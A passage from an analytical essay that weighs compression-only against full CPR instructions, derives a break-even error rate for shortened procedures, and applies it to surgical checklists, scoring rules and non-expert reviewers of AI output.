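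The trial also barely tested the effect of pauses. Its plan allowed less than five seconds for each one, and according to First10EM's *ACLS*, crews spent 83% of the time compressing in the continuous group and 77% in the 30:2 group. In Ewy's experiment, one group of pigs got about twice as many compressions as the other. The trial's difference of six percentage points was much smaller, so it's not surprising that survival hardly changed.

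These crews were also unusually good. Each group of services had to show in a trial run that it could follow the instructions. By contrast, *Significant changes in resuscitation guidelines* cites an earlier study in which paramedics gave no compressions 48% of the time and pressed to the correct depth in only 28% of compressions. Professionals don't always perform CPR well. Nichol's trial shows that 30:2 loses little or nothing to continuous compressions when crews have practised it and keep the pauses short. In an editorial quoted in MDedge's *Continuous no better than interrupted chest compressions*, the Amsterdam cardiologist Rudolph Koster suggested another explanation, that pauses for breaths may do less harm than people believe.

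Even these selected crews departed from their assigned method in 45% of the cases with usable recordings, according to *A Local Sensitivity Analysis* (Grunau, Singer and colleagues, 2018). The Bottom Line's *ROC-CCC* reports that, among only the patients whom crews treated as instructed, survival was higher with 30:2 (9.6%) than with continuous compressions (7.6%, P=0.04).

Schmicker and colleagues examined this further in 2021, using data from 26,810 patients in the trial. Crews kept to the intended method in only 54.4% of cases, and less often when that method was 30:2. When they kept to it, patients were more likely to survive with 30:2 (the odds ratios were 1.05 for 30:2 and 0.72 for continuous compressions). Schmicker and colleagues concluded that 30:2 is difficult to follow but gives better survival when crews do it correctly, which is the pattern that the argument for short procedures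 depends on.

Nobody assigned crews at random to follow or ignore the instructions, and a crew may depart from the plan because of something about the patient.

Grunau and colleagues found a different pattern among the 3,769 patients from British Columbia. Crews there had used continuous compressions since 2006, and they broke the protocol in 3.2% of cases when told to keep using them but in 27% when told to use 30:2. Most of the mistakes seem to have been slips back into the old habit, since the crews who broke the 30:2 protocol spent about as much time compressing as those in the continuous group. But 30:2 had no advantage even when crews did it as instructed. Survival was then 11.2% with 30:2 and 12.1% with continuous compressions, a difference that could easily be chance.

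The results from British Columbia weaken Schmicker's conclusion. They also suggest that how often people get a procedure wrong depends a good deal on what they are used to, so a longer procedure that someone performs every day may be safer than a short one they have just learned.

### Breaths that don't reach the lungs

A rescuer can pause compressions to give breaths and still deliver no air. Rea and colleagues raise the possibility that bystanders' breaths have no physiological effect. If so, their trial compared continuous compressions with compressions interrupted for no benefit.

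Heidenreich's medical students gave poor breaths immediately after their course, moving 3.3 litres of air a minute. Six months later they moved 1.9 litres. Untrained callers learning the technique over the phone are unlikely to do better.

Professionals also have trouble giving breaths. *Bag-Valve-Mask Ventilation and Survival From Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Idris and colleagues, 2023) used defibrillator recordings to detect lung inflation in 1,976 patients from the 30:2 group of Nichol's trial. Only 40% of patients had lung inflation in at least half of the pauses. The rest had a median of 12 pauses and 2 detectable breaths. Their crews had stopped compressions to give breaths that mostly didn't reach the lungs, and they probably didn't know it. Air often leaks out around the mask. In UT Southwestern's *UTSW findings could lead to more effective CPR delivery* (2023), Idris explains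 that people had assumed it went in whenever someone squeezed the bag.

Among patients whose lungs inflated in at least half of the pauses for breaths, 13.5% survived, compared with 4.1% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the patients. It is much larger than any difference in the randomised trials of CPR with and without breaths, so I am wary of attributing all of it to the breaths. Some patients are easier to ventilate than others, and a crew that handles the mask well is probably also good at other parts of resuscitation. Still, if the breaths caused even a third of the gap, they matter a great deal once an ambulance crew has taken over.

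This is compatible with the pig experiments, because ambulance crews arrive late. In British Columbia they took about six and a half minutes from the emergency call, and Idris's patients then received 30:2 for nearly ten minutes on average. By then the oxygen in the blood has run low. According to *Airway management and ventilation techniques*, the air that compressions move on their own also helps in the first minutes but becomes inadequate later. Breaths may therefore add little while the bystander is working alone, but a lot by the time professionals give them.

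### What the breaths cost and what they add

If breaths did nothing, the two methods would do equally well, so the short method can only do better if trying to give breaths does some harm. In these studies, the harm comes from callers who stall, minutes lost to explanation and long pauses in compressions. Short pauses seem to do very little harm, both in the pigs and in the ambulance trial. So if the dispatcher trials' gain of about two patients in a hundred is real, nearly all of it probably comes from execution errors and the time that longer instructions take. In Rea's trial, perhaps a third of the gain came from more callers starting compressions. No study shows how much of the rest came from delay and how much from pauses.

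Early breaths add little, so leaving them out does almost no harm. This doesn't save anyone by itself, but it preserves the gain from fewer mistakes. Bystanders' poor technique has the same effect, since skipping a breath that wouldn't have reached the lungs loses nothing.

Much of the gain may also have been specific to the old instructions. Starting with compressions gets callers past the point where one in ten stalled, and giving 30 compressions between pairs of breaths instead of 15 halves the number of pauses. With both changes, the full method leaves less for compression-only CPR to improve on. This may be why one-day survival was almost identical for the two methods in the pilot of the Swedish trial with trained bystanders.

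Someone who wants to shorten an AI check would therefore need to know how much time and effort each step takes, as well as what it catches. A five-second step can stay even if it rarely catches anything, while a step that catches a good deal may have to go if reviewers get stuck on it and never reach the rest. Before removing such a step, it would be worth moving it to the end, so that a reviewer who gives up on it has already done everything else.

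## When is leaving out rescue breaths harmful?

Leaving out rescue breaths is most harmful when the patient ran out of oxygen before their heart stopped, as happens in drowning, choking, many overdoses and most cardiac arrests in children. Dispatchers can give different instructions for these patients, but only if the caller reports something that points to the cause. The harm probably also grows the longer a bystander has to work alone.

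### Where the oxygen goes

After an electrical arrest, compressions alone can work for some minutes because the blood still holds oxygen. The person was usually breathing normally until seconds earlier, and the organs can't use much of that oxygen once the blood stops moving.

In an asphyxial arrest, the person stops getting air while their heart is still beating. The heart keeps pumping, and the organs use up the oxygen in the blood until the heart stops for lack of it. Compressions then circulate blood with very little oxygen in it, so the patient needs rescue breaths to replace the oxygen.

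Compressions move little or no air if the airway is blocked. Soar and Nolan (2008), in *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation for out of hospital cardiac arrest*, warn that the airway is usually blocked in an unconscious person lying on their back. They cite an experiment in which animals with a blocked airway quickly became severely short of oxygen during compression-only CPR. Even a patient whose arrest began in the heart will therefore need breaths eventually.

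### Adults whose arrest did not begin in the heart

The trial by Rea and colleagues gives some randomised evidence on these patients. The researchers had planned to compare survival by cause of arrest and, for witnessed arrests, by how quickly the ambulance came.

| Patients | Survival, compression-only | Survival, full CPR | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac cause | 15.5% | 12.3% | 3.2 (−0.5 to 6.8) |
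| Other cause | 5.0% | 7.2% | −2.2 (−6.6 to 1.9) |
| Witnessed, ambulance within 6 minutes | 29.1% | 21.3% | 7.8 (−0.5 to 15.9) |
| Witnessed, ambulance after 6 minutes | 13.6% | 14.2% | −0.6 (−7.2 to 6.1) |

Among patients with other causes, 14 of 281 survived with compression-only instructions and 18 of 251 with full instructions (P=0.29). These are far too few patients to tell whether the difference is real. A trial would need roughly 3,700 such patients, about seven times as many as Rea had, to have a good chance of detecting a gap of this size.

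The subgroup was also a weak test of whether breaths help in asphyxia. Dispatchers had tried to keep drowning and choking cases out of the trial, and only half of the 532 patients had a respiratory cause or an overdose. If breaths help mainly those patients, the others would have diluted the effect.

A better hint comes from how many patients had a pulse when the ambulance crew finished treating them. With compression-only instructions, the share was higher among cardiac patients (38.5% against 31.3%) but lower among the others (25.9% against 31.7%). Chance would rarely produce such a reversal (P=0.007), although the same test for survival was less convincing (P=0.10).

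### Children

Lack of oxygen is the most common cause of cardiac arrest in children, according to *Ventilation efficacy during paediatric cardiopulmonary resuscitation (PEDIVENT)*. In 2010, Kitamura and colleagues compared full CPR with compressions alone in a nationwide Japanese study. Among children whose arrest had a non-cardiac cause, 45 of 624 (7.2%) had a good neurological outcome a month after full CPR, and 6 of 380 (1.6%) did after compressions alone, according to Sydney HEMS's *Kids need 'proper' CPR if non-cardiac cause of arrest* (2010). The size of the effect is very uncertain because only six children in the compression-only group had a good outcome (odds ratio 5.54, interval 2.52 to 16.99).

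NEJM Clinician reports that the two methods worked equally well for arrests that began in the heart. If the bystanders who gave breaths were again the better rescuers, they should have had better results with those arrests too. Babies under one year did badly with either method, whatever the cause of the arrest.

In *Dispatcher-assisted conventional cardiopulmonary resuscitation and outcomes for paediatric out-of-hospital cardiac arrests*, Goto and colleagues later studied 8,172 Japanese children whose rescuers had a dispatcher's help. They matched children who got breaths with similar children who didn't. A month later, 6.0% of those who got breaths and 2.6% of those who didn't were alive with good brain function. The gap disappeared among children with a heart rhythm that a defibrillator could correct. Such a rhythm usually indicates a cardiac cause.

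*Dissemination of Chest Compression-Only Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation by Bystanders for Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a study of 253 Japanese students who collapsed at school, seems to contradict this. In it, 53.2% did well after compressions alone and 46.5% after full CPR, which is not a significant difference. But survival that high suggests that most of these students had a sudden cardiac problem in front of witnesses, and breaths should matter little in such cases.

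If Goto's estimate is right, leaving out the breaths prevents more than three good outcomes per hundred children. That is more than the roughly two lives per hundred that compression-only instructions seem to save among adults, though the adult figure is more trustworthy because it comes from randomised trials.

In its 2025 review, ILCOR suggests that bystanders give breaths to anyone under 18, and recommends that those who can't should at least give compressions. According to *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, Goto's group wants dispatchers to coach trained bystanders in full CPR and untrained ones in compressions only, even when the patient is a child.

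### Drowning and overdose

*Decline in rescue breathing and its impact on outcomes* (Obara, Nojima and colleagues, 2026) studied 740 children in Japan who got bystander CPR after drowning. Within 30 days, 67.6% of those given only compressions had died, compared with 41.2% of those who also got breaths. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and whether anyone saw the cardiac arrest, the risk of death was still 38% higher without breaths.

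Some of that gap may have other causes than the breaths. The registry doesn't record how long each child was under water, which could easily affect both survival and what the rescuer did. When the ambulance arrived, 49% of the children given breaths had a pulse, compared with 20% of the others. The breaths may have restarted those hearts, or some of the children may have stopped breathing while their hearts were still beating.

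The share of these drowned children who got breaths fell from about 45% in 2012 to about 30% after 2020. Obara and colleagues suspect that the promotion of compression-only CPR and fear of infection during the Covid pandemic both contributed. Japanese dispatchers had switched to compression-only instructions in 2006, according to *Temporal trends in neurologically intact survival*. A short rule meant for adults may well have spread to the patients it suits least. In *Association between the types of bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation and the survival*, three quarters of the preschool children who got bystander CPR got only compressions.

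Guidelines differ on how to resuscitate adults who have drowned. ILCOR advises laypeople to treat them like other adults in cardiac arrest, starting with compressions and adding breaths if they are trained, able and willing. It says lifeguards and health professionals should consider starting with breaths. ILCOR found no studies comparing the two orders in drowning, and chose compressions first for laypeople partly to keep training simple. Obara and colleagues note that the 2024 American guidelines recommend both compressions and breaths for all drowning victims, and that the 2025 European guidelines start with breaths.

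An opioid overdose can also stop a person's breathing before it stops their heart. The American Heart Association's 2025 guidelines include the first flowchart for members of the public responding to an overdose, which shows when to give breaths and when to give naloxone, a drug that reverses the effects of opioids (ReachMD). Signs of an overdose include slow or absent breathing, gurgling, small pupils and blue or grey lips (American Heart Association, *Updated CPR guidelines aim to save more lives*). The case for giving breaths after an overdose is based mostly on physiology. Rea's trial included 133 overdose patients, but the researchers did not report their survival separately.

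### Sorting by what the caller can see

When the American Heart Association began promoting hands-only CPR in 2008, it excluded children and anyone whose arrest seemed to have a non-cardiac cause. Soar and Nolan objected that this required laypeople to tell a cardiac arrest from a respiratory one, and nobody knew whether they could.

A dispatcher can avoid asking the caller for that diagnosis. The caller only has to report the patient's age and what happened, such as that the patient was pulled from a swimming pool or choked on food, and the dispatcher chooses the instructions.

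In Rea's trial, dispatchers tried to exclude children and victims of trauma, drowning and choking. Among the 2,104 patients who then received advanced treatment from ambulance crews, only 12 turned out to be under 18 and 57 to have had trauma or asphyxia, about 3% in total. But 14% of the patients in the final analysis had a respiratory cause or an overdose that the dispatchers' rules did not cover. A caller who finds someone unconscious in bed may not know that the cause was asthma or an overdose.

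Age is a crude guide too, since a teenager who collapses while running probably has a heart problem. Giving breaths in such a case seems to do little harm, because children with cardiac causes did about equally well with or without them. Missing an asphyxial arrest is probably worse, so it makes sense to give breaths to all children when the rescuer can manage them.

Rea and colleagues estimated that out of 1,000 patients, 115 would survive with good brain function if everyone got full CPR instructions, 144 if everyone got compression-only instructions, and 156 if each patient got the method that suited the cause of their cardiac arrest. Using compression-only instructions for everyone adds 29 survivors, and making exceptions adds another 12. These estimates treat uncertain subgroup differences as exact, and they leave out children, for whom the exceptions probably matter most.

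### How long until the ambulance comes?

Compression-only CPR is meant to keep a patient alive until someone arrives who can give oxygen properly. In Rea's trial, ambulances took six and a half minutes on average. Among witnessed arrests, compression-only CPR looked much better than CPR with rescue breaths when the ambulance came within six minutes, and no better when it took longer. The confidence intervals are wide enough that this difference could be chance, but we would expect it if the oxygen in the blood were running out.

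The harm from leaving out breaths may also depend on how long it takes for someone to start CPR. In another nationwide Japanese study, Ogawa and colleagues found that the advantage of giving breaths grew with this delay when the arrest had a non-cardiac cause, but not when it had a cardiac one (NEJM Clinician).

Orkin argues in *Push hard, push fast, if you're downtown* that guideline writers applied evidence from cities to everyone. He traced the American and European recommendations of 2010 to ten studies of adult survival, nine of which took place only in urban areas. One of the ten, from Osaka, reported separate results for patients who waited more than 15 minutes for an ambulance. A year later, 2.2% of those given breaths and compressions were alive with good brain function, compared with 0.3% of those given only compressions.

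However, the Swedish trial by Svensson and colleagues, which included large rural areas, found no difference between the methods at any ambulance delay, though it was too small to test this properly. Goto's study found no advantage for breaths in children who needed 20 minutes or more of CPR before reaching hospital, perhaps because so few survive after that long with either method. Rural bystanders may well need to give breaths, but no trial has been large enough to show it.

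Fast ambulances can also hide the value of bystander help in general. In the HeartRunner trial, researchers in the Copenhagen region randomly decided whether to alert nearby volunteers to each of 2,060 suspected cardiac arrests. Where volunteers could arrive within three minutes, 15% of patients survived 30 days with an alert and 17% without one. Where they needed three to nine minutes, the figures were 13% and 14%. Ambulances arrived in only about seven minutes, and the lead researcher, Fredrik Folke, told the European Society of Cardiology that volunteers may have had too little time to make a difference. He would like volunteer alerts tested where ambulances are slower.

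### Compressing a beating heart

The dispatcher's two questions produce many false alarms. About 37% of the people screened in Rea's trial were not in arrest. Full CPR carries the same risk of needless compressions, but a simple telephone procedure is safe only if those compressions do little damage.

The best data come from King County in Washington State, one of the places where Rea ran the trial. White, Rogers and colleagues (2010), in *Dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, followed 1,700 adults for whom dispatchers had started CPR instructions. Of these, 938 were in cardiac arrest and 762 were not, but 313 of the 762 received chest compressions anyway. The researchers found out what happened to 247 of those 313. Twenty-nine had some discomfort, and six had injuries that the compressions likely or possibly caused. Five people had fractures, and nobody had damage to an internal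 organ.

Williamson, Heng and colleagues (2024), in *Does delivering chest compressions to patients who are not in cardiac arrest*, reviewed five studies with 1,031 such patients. Fewer than 1% had injuries, and none of the studies attributed a death to the compressions. The true injury rate may be higher, because the review counts three fractures from King County but White and colleagues reported five, and because some patients never went to hospital. Even so, serious harm seems rare. Most of these patients had compressions for less than five minutes, which may be why they were injured far less often than people in cardiac arrest, 30% to 45% of whom are injured by CPR.

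### What makes the omission safe

Leaving out the breaths is reasonably safe under five conditions, and a shortened AI check would need its own version of each.

1. The missing step adds little in most cases. About 70% of the adults in Rea's trial had a cardiac cause, so their blood probably still held useful oxygen at first.
2. An untrained person can report the signs of most exceptions, and someone with more knowledge decides what to do about them. This works for age and water, and much less well for overdoses and lung disease.
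3. Patients whom the sorting misses still get some benefit. Compressions alone are a poor treatment for a drowned child, but ILCOR still recommends them over doing nothing.
4. Skilled help arrives before the missing step becomes essential. In a city it usually does, while a rural bystander may be alone for too long.
5. A false alarm does little harm, as seems to be true of a few minutes of unnecessary compressions.

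## At what error rate does a shorter procedure beat a fuller one?

The break-even error rate depends on how much worse the short procedure's result is than that of the full one done correctly, and on how bad the result is when someone does the full one wrong. If the short procedure's result is halfway between the results of doing the full one right and doing it wrong, the short one is better for any group that gets the full one wrong more than half the time.

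### The formula

Suppose a group attempts the full procedure and a share p of them do it correctly. Let C be the result when they do it correctly and W the result when they do it wrongly. The result could be the share of patients who survive, or the share of faults a reviewer catches. The group's average result is

pC + (1 − p)W

Let S be the average result when the same people use the short procedure. The short procedure wins when S is larger than the average above. Solving for p gives

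p < (S − W) / (C − W)

as long as C is larger than W. The right-hand side is the break-even rate, which measures how far S lies along the way from W to C.

If S is as high as C, the break-even rate is 100% and the full procedure can't do better. That may have been true in British Columbia, where patients did no better with 30:2 even when ambulance crews performed it as instructed. If S is no higher than W, the break-even rate is zero or less, and people should use the full procedure however badly they perform it. So a high error rate alone doesn't justify a short procedure.

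### A worked example from the 1980s

Bray and colleagues mention a 1980s study in which survival was 31% when bystanders performed 15:2 correctly, 8% when they performed it incorrectly, and 20% when they gave only compressions. The two procedures therefore break even when (20 − 8) / (31 − 8), or 52%, of bystanders perform 15:2 correctly, which is an error rate of 48%.

They also report that lay bystanders performed 15:2 CPR correctly 42% of the time and health professionals 58%. At those rates, full CPR would give 17.7% survival when laypeople perform it and 21.3% when professionals do. Compressions alone would give 20%, so this modest difference in skill is enough to make the short method better for laypeople and the full one better for professionals.

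The logic is sound, but the original study suggests that 42% and 58% are the wrong inputs for the formula. *Quality and efficiency of bystander CPR* (Van Hoeyweghen, Bossaert and colleagues, 1993) covered 3,306 cardiac arrests in Belgium, 885 of which involved bystander CPR. Bystanders gave correct full CPR in 52% of those 885 cases, incorrect full CPR in 11%, compressions only in 31% and breaths only in 6%. Among bystanders who tried full CPR, 83% (52 of every 63) did it correctly.

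Two groups at 42% and 58% cannot average 83%. The two figures are probably shares of all bystander CPR, so someone who gave good compressions without breaths would count as not having performed 15:2 correctly. An earlier paper from the same research group, *Bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Bossaert and Van Hoeyweghen, 1989), supports this reading. It counted 406 lay rescuers and 592 health workers. Weighting 42% and 58% by those numbers gives about 51%, close to the 52% of all attempts.

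The survival figures of 31%, 8% and 20% apply only to patients in ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that a defibrillator can correct. A table in *Research Supporting Q-CPR™ Measurement and Feedback Technology* shows this. The document is a booklet of abstracts from Laerdal, which sells CPR feedback devices. Survival among all patients was about half as high, but using those rates barely changes the break-even error rate.

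| | Ventricular fibrillation only | All patients |
|---|---|---|
| Full CPR, correct (C) | 31% | 16% |
| Full CPR, incorrect (W) | 8% | 4% |
| Compressions only (S) | 20% | 10% |
| No bystander CPR | 15% | 7% |
| Break-even rate | 52% | 50% |

Survival here meant being awake 14 days after CPR. With 83% of attempts correct, full CPR would give about 27% survival in ventricular fibrillation, compared with 20% for compressions alone. Taken at face value, the study favours full CPR for bystanders who chose to try it.

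The better method could still differ between groups. According to Laerdal, the ambulance teams in the 1989 paper rated chest compressions as bad in 19% of cases when a health worker gave them, 30% when an unrelated layperson did and 45% when a family member did. If people get full CPR wrong at the same rates, health workers do it correctly 81% of the time, far above the break-even rate, and family members 55% of the time, just above it. Mistakes with the breaths would probably take family members below it. But bad compressions also spoil compression-only CPR, so survival with the short method would be below 20% when family members give it. The comparison therefore needs a separate S for each group, which the study doesn't provide.

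People also make mistakes with the short method. In *A randomized trial of video self-instruction in cardiopulmonary resuscitation for lay persons*, only 4.9% of people who learned continuous compressions got at least 90% of their compressions right. The figure was 3.0% for untrained people and 10.1% for people who learned compressions with breaths, but neither group differed significantly from the continuous-compressions group. A fair comparison uses both procedures as people actually perform them. If a designer assumes that only the short one is performed perfectly, it will look better than it is.

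The Belgian figures also show why it matters which part a short procedure keeps. Only 2% of patients survived when bystanders gave breaths without compressions, compared with 7% when bystanders gave no CPR. The breaths-only group had only about 50 patients, but nothing in these figures suggests that keeping the breaths instead of the compressions would have worked.

### Why the Belgian numbers only illustrate the logic

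All these survival figures are unadjusted, so the bystanders who performed full CPR correctly may have reached healthier patients. ILCOR's reviewers left the study out of their formal evidence for this reason and used it only as background to their recommendation (Bray, Cash and colleagues, 2024, *Bystander (without DA-CPR) compression-only CPR compared with conventional CPR in adults*).

The teams judged CPR quality by feeling for a pulse in the patient's arteries during compressions, watching the chest move, and forming their own opinion of the technique. A pulse may be easier to feel in a patient who has a better chance of surviving anyway. If so, some of the gap between "correct" and "incorrect" CPR is due to the patient's condition rather than the technique.

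The samples are also small. Only 38 patients in ventricular fibrillation received incorrect full CPR, and three of them (8%) survived. Another 113 received compressions only, so few that their true survival rate, S, could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 29%. The break-even rate would be 26% at the low end of that range and 91% at the high end. With that much uncertainty in S alone, we can't use the formula to determine which method these bystanders should have used.

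Two other studies from the period also found higher survival after good CPR. Laerdal summarises a 1994 study by Wik and others in which 23% of patients survived after good bystander CPR, 1% after bad CPR and 6% after none. In a 1995 study by Gallagher and others, survival was 4.6% after effective CPR, 1.4% after ineffective CPR and 0.8% after none. The difference between effective and ineffective CPR remained after adjustment for other factors, including the delay before CPR began. Slightly under half of bystanders met the standard in each study. However, both studies required visible chest expansion, so a bystander who gave excellent compressions but no breaths would have failed. Neither study can therefore provide a value for S, or for how often people succeed when they attempt the full method.

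### People who never start

The formula assumes that everyone attempts whichever procedure they are given. In CPR, much of the case for the short method is that more people will attempt it. Let N be the result when nobody does anything, and let r be the number of people who start the short procedure for each person who starts the full one. Each person who starts adds the difference between their result and N. The short procedure then wins when

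r(S − N) > pC + (1 − p)W − N

which gives a new break-even rate:

p < (N + r(S − N) − W) / (C − W)

When r is 1, this is the same as the original formula. In the trial by Rea and colleagues, about 11% more callers began compressions with the short instructions, so r was about 1.1. This raises the break-even rate only from 52% to about 55% with the Belgian figures for ventricular fibrillation. If 50% more people helped with the short method, the break-even rate would be 63%, and if twice as many helped, it would be 74%.

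To beat bystanders who get full CPR right 83% of the time, the short method would have to get about 2.4 times as many people to start CPR. A slightly friendlier script won't do that, but a public campaign might in a place where hardly anyone helps. The answer also depends heavily on N, the outcome when no one acts, because recruiting more people to use the short procedure achieves very little if doing nothing is almost as good.

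Bad CPR probably does little good, rather than harm. In Gallagher's study, even ineffective CPR went with slightly higher survival than none. Incorrect CPR looks worse than no CPR in the Belgian data, but Van Hoeyweghen and colleagues concluded that they had not observed a harmful effect. If the harm were real, persuading people to start a method they would perform badly could lead to more deaths.

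### A checklist for people who already know how

The surgical safety checklist is a well-known short procedure in medicine and an obvious candidate for testing the rule outside CPR. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial of a 19-item list at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The surgical team confirms items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include the patient's identity and whether someone has given antibiotics and counted the sponges.

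The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after teams began using the checklist, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The share of patients for whom teams completed all six tracked safety steps rose from 34% to 57%.

The surgeons still performed the whole operation, and the checklist added a few minutes of checking, so this isn't a case of a short procedure beating a full one. The checklist was meant to raise p in the formula, the share of correct executions, while compression-only CPR accepts a low p and switches to a different procedure. A reminder raises p only for people who already have the skill. An anaesthetist who forgot the antibiotics can give them as soon as a nurse asks, but a list that says "give two breaths" won't help a caller who can't make a seal around the patient's mouth.

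It is also unclear how much the reminders helped. At one hospital, teams already completed all six steps for 94% of patients, and that rate stayed the same, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Haynes and colleagues suggest that team briefings may have helped, or that staff did better because they knew someone was watching. Their study compared each hospital before and after the change, without a control group.

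The results in Ontario were much weaker. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds of death runs from 20% lower to 3% higher, which allows for a modest benefit but rules out a halving like the one Haynes and colleagues saw.

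Poor execution may explain part of the difference. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations, but they supplied these figures themselves, and the province did not require formal team training. The Hospitalist covered the accompanying editorial, by Lucian Leape of Harvard, under the headline "Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely." Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death there were 77% lower than before among patients with a complete checklist, and no lower among those with a partial one.

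The Dutch result resembles the Belgian CPR data and deserves the same suspicion. Staff may well skip items in an emergency, when the patient is already more likely to die. Urbach and colleagues think this selection probably explains much of the apparent harm from incomplete checklists. It could also inflate the apparent benefit of complete ones. The same doubt applies to *Pooled analysis of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist use and mortality*, which found lower mortality where teams reported using the checklist, even after adjusting for differences between patients.

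Later before-and-after studies haven't settled the matter. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* attributes a 62% fall in deaths to a checklist for heart surgery. It also cites an Australian study with a 23% fall and an Italian study that found fewer deaths at 90 days but no difference at 30. Checklists probably help when teams use them properly, but it's unclear by how much. None of these studies shows that a short list can replace expertise.

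### A rule that replaces a judgment

Simple scoring rules are a closer match to compression-only CPR. In *Simple rules to guide expert decisions*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020) built rules that a person can apply without a computer. They used past cases to find the few facts that best predict an outcome, then gave each fact a small whole-number weight. The user adds up the points and compares the total with a threshold.

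"Simple Rules for Complex Decisions" takes as its main example the decision to release or detain a defendant before trial. A rule based on only the defendant's age and record of missed court dates substantially outperformed judges' unaided decisions. Across 22 kinds of decision, similarly simple rules came close to the accuracy of complex statistical models that used much more information.

A judge who weighed every fact perfectly would do at least as well as the rule, since the judge also knows the defendant's age and record. The rule does better because judges don't weigh the facts perfectly, and the rule always gives the same answer for the same facts. In the formula's terms, C is high, the average is disappointing, and S is in between. Part of the comparison with judges relies on estimates, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have come to court.

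The rule replaces the judge's skill at prediction with two facts that a clerk could look up. The knowledge comes from whoever designed the procedure, as it does with the dispatcher's two questions. Jung and colleagues could supply it because they had many past cases with known outcomes. Without such cases, a designer who picks two facts and some weights is guessing.

### What to measure before using the rule

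The most reliable way to compare the two procedures is to randomly assign people to the full or the short one and compare the average results, as in the dispatcher trials. Researchers can do this without knowing C, W or p. The formula is useful for predicting whether the result will hold for a different group, and for deciding whether to shorten a procedure or train people to do it properly.

Anyone who relies on the formula needs all of its quantities for the people and cases in question, and some are harder to measure than they look. People who perform the full procedure correctly tend to be more capable in other ways, so comparing them with people who fail exaggerates the gap between C and W. It would be better to train a randomly chosen group until they can do the procedure, then measure their results. The share of correct executions has to come from watching people work, because self-reported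 rates can reveal little, as Ontario's figures show. It must also be the share among people who attempted the full procedure, and using a different share seems to be the error in the example from the 1980s.

C, W and S should account for harm as well as benefit, including harm from false alarms, because a procedure that catches more faults by rejecting nearly everything isn't an improvement. Different cases may also need separate calculations. For example, the break-even rate is lower for a drowned child, so even a fairly clumsy rescuer should probably try rescue breaths.

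Finally, the break-even rate needs a margin of error. If a group gets the full procedure right 45% of the time and the break-even rate could be anywhere from 26% to 91%, the formula gives no reason to choose one procedure over the other. Training a group just below the break-even rate might also cost less than switching it to a new procedure. On the Belgian figures, people who get full CPR right 42% of the time would need to improve by only about 10 percentage points for the full method to be the better choice.

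## What mistakes do non-expert reviewers of AI make?

Non-expert reviewers skip checks, miss faults they don't know enough to recognise, accept answers because the AI is usually right, and pay less attention as the work goes on. The CPR argument holds only if execution errors, meaning skipped checks and lapses of attention, dominate. They probably dominate when programmers approve a coding agent's commands. When people judge an AI system's answers, missing knowledge and deference to the AI seem to do more damage, and a shorter procedure doesn't fix either. Hardly anyone has measured what goes wrong when people watch a running system for hours.

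### Skipping the check

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. People who liked AI also corrected fewer wrong suggestions.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied checking in more detail. Its 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each used a coding agent to write six functions. In two of these tasks, the agent's code had a hidden fault, such as a missed requirement or a failure on an unusual input. The code still passed the automatic checks, but the instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functionality. To find the fault, participants had to read the code, think through the requirements or try inputs of their own.

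Participants found and fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on those tasks and 5.8 minutes on the ones where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent looking. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their code had really performed, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants were unlikely to have learned much Python in that time, so the improvement probably came from checking harder or from getting used to the setup.

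Some people skip checks on purpose. Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when the stakes were low or they were in a hurry. One called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others noticed only afterwards that they hadn't checked, for instance when the AI had cited an article that didn't exist.

### Not recognising the fault

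More skilled programmers also fixed more of the hidden faults in the experiment. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These rates are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Skilled programmers may also skip fewer checks because checking is easier for them. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants who missed a fault had often done some checking, but their checks were too general to expose it, or they saw signs of it and misread them. They seldom suspected anything was wrong. In 34 of 43 misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so advice to look again when in doubt would rarely have helped.

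Opening the cited source is an obvious candidate for a short review procedure. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

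In the 48 cases where the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, doctors who saw no support for the AI in the sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Doctors who thought a source did support the AI kept theirs in only 8 of 23, so most of them gave up a correct answer even though they had carried out the step.

Those numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. Checking the source was still a useful test overall, since the AI was right 93% of the time when most of the doctors thought the source supported its answer, and 66% when they didn't. The test fails when a wrong answer comes with a source that seems to support it, which would presumably mislead a layperson more often than a dermatologist.

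### When the AI is better than its reviewer

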